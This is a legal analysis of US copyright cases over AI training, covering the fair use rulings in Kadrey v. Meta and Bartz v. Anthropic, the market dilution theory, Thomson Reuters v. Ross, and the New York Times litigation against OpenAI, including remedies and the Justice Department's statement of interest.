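She overstated the point when she told Rozenshtein that Chhabria "just didn't care" about piracy. He rejected Meta's argument that the source of the books was irrelevant, and said it could count against a developer whose downloads helped the pirate sites, for example by earning them advertising revenue. The authors had offered no evidence that Meta's downloads did so. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file may also pass pieces of it to others, and Chhabria left open the authors' separate claim that Meta had distributed their books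 in this way.

Her summary of Alsup's view of pirated data, "definitely NOT fair use", also needs a qualification. He ruled that the library of pirated books was not fair use, but he held that the training copies were, and he did not exclude those Anthropic had made from pirated files. He doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it, but said he did not have to decide that.

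Chhabria would judge such a developer's download by its ultimate purpose, training, and would probably excuse it unless the author could show market harm. Alsup would treat the download as a separate use and would probably find infringement. Their actual results differed partly because the facts did. Meta's witnesses knew of no downloads unrelated to training, while Anthropic had planned to store its books "forever".

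On dilution, Samuelson's slide puts "science fiction", in quotation marks, beside Alsup's name, but the phrase does not appear in his order. It suggests that he thought a flood of competing books too far-fetched to consider, when in fact he assumed it would happen. He compared it to the competing works that might result from teaching schoolchildren to write well, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. His objection was legal, so better evidence would not overcome it. Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little time or creativity.

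### The theory of market dilution

Samuelson illustrates dilution with an example about mushrooms. Suppose a developer copies a writer's guide to mushrooms and trains a model on it. The writer's case then depends on whether that developer's model, not just another company's, can produce mushroom guides, whether people use it to produce them, and whether readers choose them over the writer's guide.

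Training on copyrighted books must also have made the model meaningfully better at the task. If a model trained only on public domain books would have flooded the market just as much, copying the guide caused no extra harm. Finally, the loss must be substantial, since courts tolerate a little competition from a transformative use.

Chhabria asked the authors' side about nearly all of these points and found no answers. He did see plenty of evidence for the benefit of training on books. He expected the damage to vary widely. Gardening books, news reports, and romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable to him, but he thought readers who want Agatha Christie would still buy her books. He worried more about an unknown writer who might have become the next Agatha Christie.

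Even after proving all the facts, the writer needs a court to accept that sales lost to a non-infringing book count as market harm. The US Copyright Office supported that view in a report on AI training, which it released in pre-publication form in May 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 comments. Samuelson says the report introduced the phrase "market dilution". The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, with research and education more likely to qualify than commercial uses. The Office advises Congress, and its reports do not bind courts. President Trump fired its head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the release, and she has said he did so because of the report's conclusions.

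The statute's wording gives the theory some support, because it does not require the effect on the market to come through an infringing copy. Chhabria reasoned that someone who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human one has still substituted one book for the other. He accepted that dilution had not decided earlier cases, and explained that a single similar novel hardly affects another's sales, while a model can generate millions of works.

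The main objection is that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who take none of their expression. Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet made this argument in an amicus brief supporting Anthropic (Copyright Law Professors, 2026). They argued that the Constitution lets Congress protect authors' own writings, not whole genres, and that penalising lawful works because people made them with AI would violate the First Amendment.

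Part of this objection doesn't apply to Chhabria's theory, which would still let anyone write about mushrooms, with or without AI. The developer would be liable for copying the guide, and the competing books would be evidence of the harm that the copying caused. Lee and Tushnet have a stronger argument in the Sega case, in which the court excused copying that led to competing games. Chhabria distinguished that case because Accolade had used only functional parts of Sega's code, whereas a model writes better because it learned from authors' expression. Much of the legal dispute depends on whether that distinction holds.

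Samuelson is closer to the objectors. She told Rozenshtein that the theory was very novel, and that the feared collapse in human writing had not happened so far and the prediction needed empirical testing. Her point that an output can share a book's information without infringing does not rebut Chhabria's reasoning, because he treated only the training copies as potentially infringing. She also argued that sellers of AI-written books cannot earn much because nobody can own the copyright in those books. But free books can take readers from paid ones, a possibility Chhabria had raised.

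Rozenshtein asked why authors should have a right to avoid dilution if they have no right to the market for training licences. Samuelson said she had had the same reaction. There is an answer in Chhabria's reasoning, since every fair use case involves a lost licence fee, whereas lost book sales are a loss in a market that authors already have. Her doubt about licensing is harder to answer. Chhabria expected developers and copyright owners to work out licences, but Samuelson could not see how anyone would calculate a fair payment to each of millions of authors. She nevertheless ended her November 2025 slides by granting that the plaintiffs "have a point" as a matter of equity, because developers expect enormous profits and have generally paid authors nothing.

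### Since the rulings

On 27 June 2025 Chhabria also rejected the Kadrey authors' claim about copyright management information because he had already found the copying to be fair use, according to Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025). In 2026 the thirteen authors asked him for permission to appeal his fair use decision. They argued that judges had already ruled differently on a new question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

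The next test of dilution is Concord v. Anthropic, before Judge Eumi Lee in the same district. In March 2026, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

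Unlike the Kadrey plaintiffs, the publishers are relying on dilution. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Anthropic has attacked their evidence by quoting Universal, which told investors it saw "no indication" that AI royalty dilution was a material issue for its revenue. The remark is awkward for the publishers, but it concerns Universal's present revenue and does not rule out later harm.

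Lee scheduled the summary judgment hearing for 21 October 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a daylong hearing she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a later hearing she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get a clear answer about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. As of those hearings, she had not decided whether dilution counts. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a separate complaint by music publishers over more than 20,000 songs, but let them amend it.

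In re Mosaic LLM, a suit by authors against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML over a collection of pirated books, has not produced a fair use ruling either. Judge Charles Breyer moved the summary judgment hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

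## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and New York Times v. OpenAI

Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020, more than two years before the first suits over generative AI. Ross lost in the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is much larger and has not yet had a fair use ruling.

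### Ross: a search tool that learned from headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Anyone may copy the judicial opinions on it, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a rival that would answer legal questions in plain language. Its tool only returned passages from a bank of about ten million opinions and did not generate new text, as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

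To train the tool, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross then hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's tool therefore learned partly from matches Westlaw's editors had made.

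#### One judge, two rulings

Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge on the Third Circuit, heard this case as a trial judge in Delaware. In September 2023 he largely denied both sides' requests for summary judgment. He held that a jury should decide most of the issues, including whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether Ross had made fair use of them, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). As the trial approached, he "studied the case materials more closely" and invited the parties to argue the questions again.

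On 11 February 2025 Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters. He had concluded that the parties disagreed mainly about how the law applied to the facts, which a judge could decide without a jury. He found that Ross's use of the headnotes was not transformative because Ross had taken them to build a research tool that would compete with Westlaw. Ross argued that the headnotes were only an intermediate step that no user ever saw, and relied on cases like Sega v. Accolade. Bibas replied that those cases concerned computer code and that Ross had not needed to copy the headnotes to achieve its purpose.

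The nature of the work favoured Ross because writing a headnote takes less creativity than writing a novel. The amount taken also favoured Ross because it showed none of the headnotes to the public. The market effect favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross meant to replace Westlaw and its copying could affect a potential market in licences for AI training data. Bibas gave purpose and market effect more weight than the other two factors. He stressed that he was considering only non-generative AI.

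His view of licensing differs from that of Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who held four months later that authors have no right to a market in training licences.

#### 25,000 headnotes or 2,243?

In her November 2025 slides, Samuelson says that Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copying 25,000 headnotes, but Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243. These seem to be counts of different things. Samuelson's figure matches the number of memos, and the appeals court said only that the memo writers had used "thousands" of headnotes. Bibas's figure covers only the headnotes on which he ruled for Thomson Reuters.

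Bibas examined 2,830 headnotes. Ross's expert had said that the corresponding memo questions closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared all three texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. He left roughly 5,000 more for a jury, according to *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026).

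### The Ross appeal

Before Bibas changed his mind, Samuelson called Ross's fair use defence "quite persuasive" in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*. She also described Ross's tool as generative, which the courts did not. Randy Goebel, an AI researcher, and Larry Ullman, a programming author, later told the appeals court that the distinction between generative and non-generative systems was scientifically wrong, but the judges kept to it.

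Samuelson then joined four other copyright professors, Rebecca Tushnet, Matthew Sag, Christopher Sprigman and Edward Lee, in an amicus brief supporting Ross, according to Legal Tech Monitor. They argued that Ross had used the headnotes to train a model, not to convey their expression, as in the book-scanning cases. They also argued that the headnotes had thin protection at most, because they were factual and left their writers little room for creativity. They said Bibas had misapplied Warhol v. Goldsmith by treating competition between two businesses as if Ross had offered a substitute for the headnotes' expression.

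The professors had a good point about expression, since nobody could read Westlaw's headnotes on Ross's service. But lawyers use headnotes largely to find the right passage in an opinion, and Ross's tool did that job too. The hard question is whether a court should count customers lost to a product that does the same job without displaying any of the copied words. Tushnet told Jahner that Bibas and Chhabria were both wrong to count competition from outputs that did not infringe.

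Bibas let Ross appeal two questions before trial: whether the headnotes and Westlaw's classification system were original, and whether Ross's use was fair. He called both questions "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent most of the 11 June 2026 argument on fair use. Mark Davies, for Ross, said the company had converted the headnotes into data that taught a machine "how to think like a lawyer". When Judge Emil Bove pressed him, Davies conceded that the two products were "at some level" the same for a user looking for a case. Bove also doubted the comparison with Sega, because Ross already had the opinions and still chose to use the headnotes. When Davies relied on the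 two lesser factors, Judge Felipe Restrepo asked incredulously whether Ross could win with those while losing the two that mattered most.

Davies also relied on ASTM v. UpCodes, which the Third Circuit had decided in April. A website had republished technical standards that were part of building codes, and the court held that this was probably fair use. That decision depended on the standards body's failure to prove harm, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters had better evidence, since Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw and some law firms had switched to it.

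The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Authors Alliance complained in the title of its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Bibas had rejected the same defence because he thought a point of law could be stated in many ways.

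In her 2025 slides, Samuelson had asked whether Bartz and Kadrey would influence the appeal. Ross lost despite those rulings, and the facts were much worse for it than for Anthropic or Meta. People used Ross for the same task as Westlaw, whereas they use Claude and Llama for many tasks unrelated to reading a particular novel. Jake Linford, a law professor who had joined another amicus brief, told Jahner before the argument that AI companies could easily distinguish a victory for Thomson Reuters from their own cases.

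Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nevertheless reports that lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The reasoning may be more useful to newspapers than to novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes more directly with newspapers than with novels.

### What sets the Times apart

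The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Like the authors, it objects to the copying of its work for training. It also alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles, a kind of evidence the authors' early claims about output lacked.

Samuelson acknowledged in her remedies column that determined users can sometimes extract text that a model has memorised. She added that models such as GPT-4 rarely produced exact or even substantially similar copies. If she is right, the Times could win its claims over particular passages and still lose its claim over training.

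The Times can also point to an existing market for licences, which is why Samuelson rated its chances above those of most plaintiffs in February 2024. Courts have since disagreed about whether that market counts in a fair use analysis. Bibas's ruling supports the Times on this point, but the rulings in Bartz and Kadrey do not. News publishers' deals with AI developers do not prove that training requires permission, because the developers may be paying for articles behind a paywall or for fast access to new ones.

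The Times is in a weaker position than a novelist on the nature of the work. Samuelson's slides describe copyright in fact-intensive works as "thinner", though she was discussing non-profit researchers, not this case. A chatbot does not infringe copyright by reporting facts that a Times journalist spent months discovering, unless it copies the journalist's expression.

### What a court could order

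Samuelson used the Times's complaint as a leading example in her column on remedies, written when there were 16 AI copyright lawsuits. She focused more on what a court should do if a plaintiff won than on who would win.

She began with statutory damages, which Congress allowed because copyright owners sometimes cannot prove their losses, or can do so only at great expense. An award need not bear any relation to the loss. It can range from $750 to $30,000 a work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and either side can insist that a jury choose the amount. Only owners who registered their works before the infringement began are eligible. Samuelson thought that the Times might qualify because it registers regularly, but that most of the people in the class actions would not.

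Suppose a newspaper proves that a developer infringed 20,000 registered articles, which it would have licensed for $10 each. Its actual loss is $200,000. Samuelson suggests that a modest multiple of the loss might be sensible for reckless or wilful infringement, and three times the loss would be $600,000. But statutory damages would be at least $15 million, or $750 per article, and could reach $600 million for ordinary infringement and $3 billion for wilful infringement.

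The total also depends on what counts as one work, because the Copyright Act treats a compilation as a single work for this purpose. If the court counted the 400 daily issues in which the articles appeared, rather than the articles themselves, the range would fall to between $300,000 and $60 million. The copyright lawyer Heather Meeker similarly argued in the Ross appeal that the headnotes were protectable only as part of Westlaw's database, not as 2,243 separate works.

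Samuelson found very large awards hard to justify, since most training data came from the open internet and the actual losses might be tiny or non-existent. She warned that such awards could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. Anthropic later settled with authors for roughly $3,000 a book, about four times the statutory minimum.

#### Destroying a model

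American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of materials used to make them. Four of the 16 complaints explicitly asked for models to be destroyed. The Times made the broadest request, asking the court to destroy "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times works", although only OpenAI and Microsoft were defendants.

Samuelson took the threat seriously but saw several difficulties. A training dataset is separate from a model, and different organisations may have made them. The copying that produced the dataset can infringe even if the finished model does not, and the model generally contains no recognisable expression from the works. A court can order a developer to destroy its own copies of an openly released model, but it cannot recover everyone else's.

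A winning plaintiff has no automatic right to this remedy. Samuelson wrote that courts might refuse it if the dataset contains non-infringing material, the developer has invested heavily in the model, or destruction would harm the public. Harm to the public seems the best of these reasons. Protecting large investments would favour the developers that spent the most on copying.

Courts have similar discretion over injunctions. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to grant music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order before a final ruling, so her refusal does not show whether she would grant an injunction if the publishers won.

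Samuelson had expected the Ross case to be an early test of whether a court would order a model destroyed, because Thomson Reuters also wanted that remedy and the trial was due in August 2024. That trial did not take place, and the appeal concerned only originality and fair use. Ross has gone out of business, so the case is a poor test of whether a court would issue such an order against a model that millions of people use.

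She was more dismissive of a class action against Alphabet whose plaintiffs asked the court to create an "AI Council" to approve products before their release. "Good luck with that," she wrote, arguing that such regulation was a matter for legislatures. She also thought it would be inappropriate for a court to make developers buy a collective licence, because no licensing body had permission from all the affected owners.

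### The New York litigation

In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan as a multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles similar federal cases from several districts before trial. The plaintiffs include the Times and other news organisations, the Authors Guild, and novelists such as George R.R. Martin.

In an opinion on the motions to dismiss, dated 4 April 2025, Stein let the newspapers' main copyright claims proceed, including those over copying more than three years before they sued. He dismissed their unfair competition claims and some of their claims about copyright management information (CMI). In a later ruling he dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask automated programs not to collect certain pages. The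 court called the files "merely requests", according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026).

#### Contributory infringement after Cox v. Sony

Stein also let the newspapers pursue contributory infringement, the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft are responsible for infringement by their users. In her November 2025 slides, Samuelson discussed the leading case on the subject, Cox v. Sony, which was then before the Supreme Court. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that people were sharing music illegally on their accounts, and a jury had awarded $1 billion. Samuelson asked whether it should matter that many of these accounts belonged to institutions such as hospitals, where innocent people would lose internet access.

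The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which can be shown by its encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. This makes the newspapers' contributory claims much harder to prove, because ChatGPT has many lawful uses and OpenAI says it tries to prevent the reproduction of protected text. The decision does not affect the claims that OpenAI itself infringed by copying articles for training.

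Samuelson had noticed another weakness in contributory claims. They require someone else to have infringed, so the plaintiffs must in effect accuse ordinary users of infringement. If those users' prompts and outputs are fair use, the claim against the developer may fail, as the claim against Sony over the Betamax did.

#### The Justice Department takes a side

On 1 September 2026 the US government, which is not a party, told Stein that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) relies on separating training from output. The department argued that training copies cannot replace an article because they reveal nothing to the public, and that courts should judge any infringing outputs separately. It rejected market dilution, arguing that only substantially similar outputs can cause the kind of harm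 that counts.

The department's main example was Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that under Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. The comparison leaves out the scale of AI output, which was Chhabria's main concern.

The department also argued on policy grounds that compulsory licensing would weaken American companies against foreign rivals, leave the market to the largest developers and subsidise "old mainstream media companies". It went further than Samuelson on remedies. She left courts to decide whether to order the destruction of models, whereas the department argued that a "tiny sliver" of outputs reproducing articles could not justify a remedy that threatened training itself.

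Sag, who had signed the Ross brief with Samuelson, agreed with most of the statement but thought it separated training from output too categorically. He gave the example of a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced new stories copying their characters and plots. Those outputs would show a good deal about why the model was trained. Samuelson's reading of Sega leads to a similar conclusion, because it allows the purpose of the eventual product to affect whether the earlier copying was fair. Sag also pointed out that Stein is free to ignore the government.

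Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross before the end of the month. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the department's view of market harm, since Ross's tool never displayed a headnote. But Stein does not have to follow the Third Circuit, because New York is in the Second Circuit. The department repeatedly cited the Second Circuit's Google Books decision.

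#### Where the case stands

Both sides asked Stein for summary judgment in September 2026. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their works, some of them from pirate sources, and that its outputs can infringe too. OpenAI says that its training was fair use and its outputs do not infringe. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) reported that in October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict over funding, which the author denies. The plaintiffs did not oppose the study's removal and will have to prove market dilution without it.

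On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side. Samuelson and Sprigman filed one supporting neither party (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The parties' last written arguments were due the same day, and the date for oral argument was to be set later. By late November Stein had not ruled on fair use or decided whether the book authors could sue as a class.
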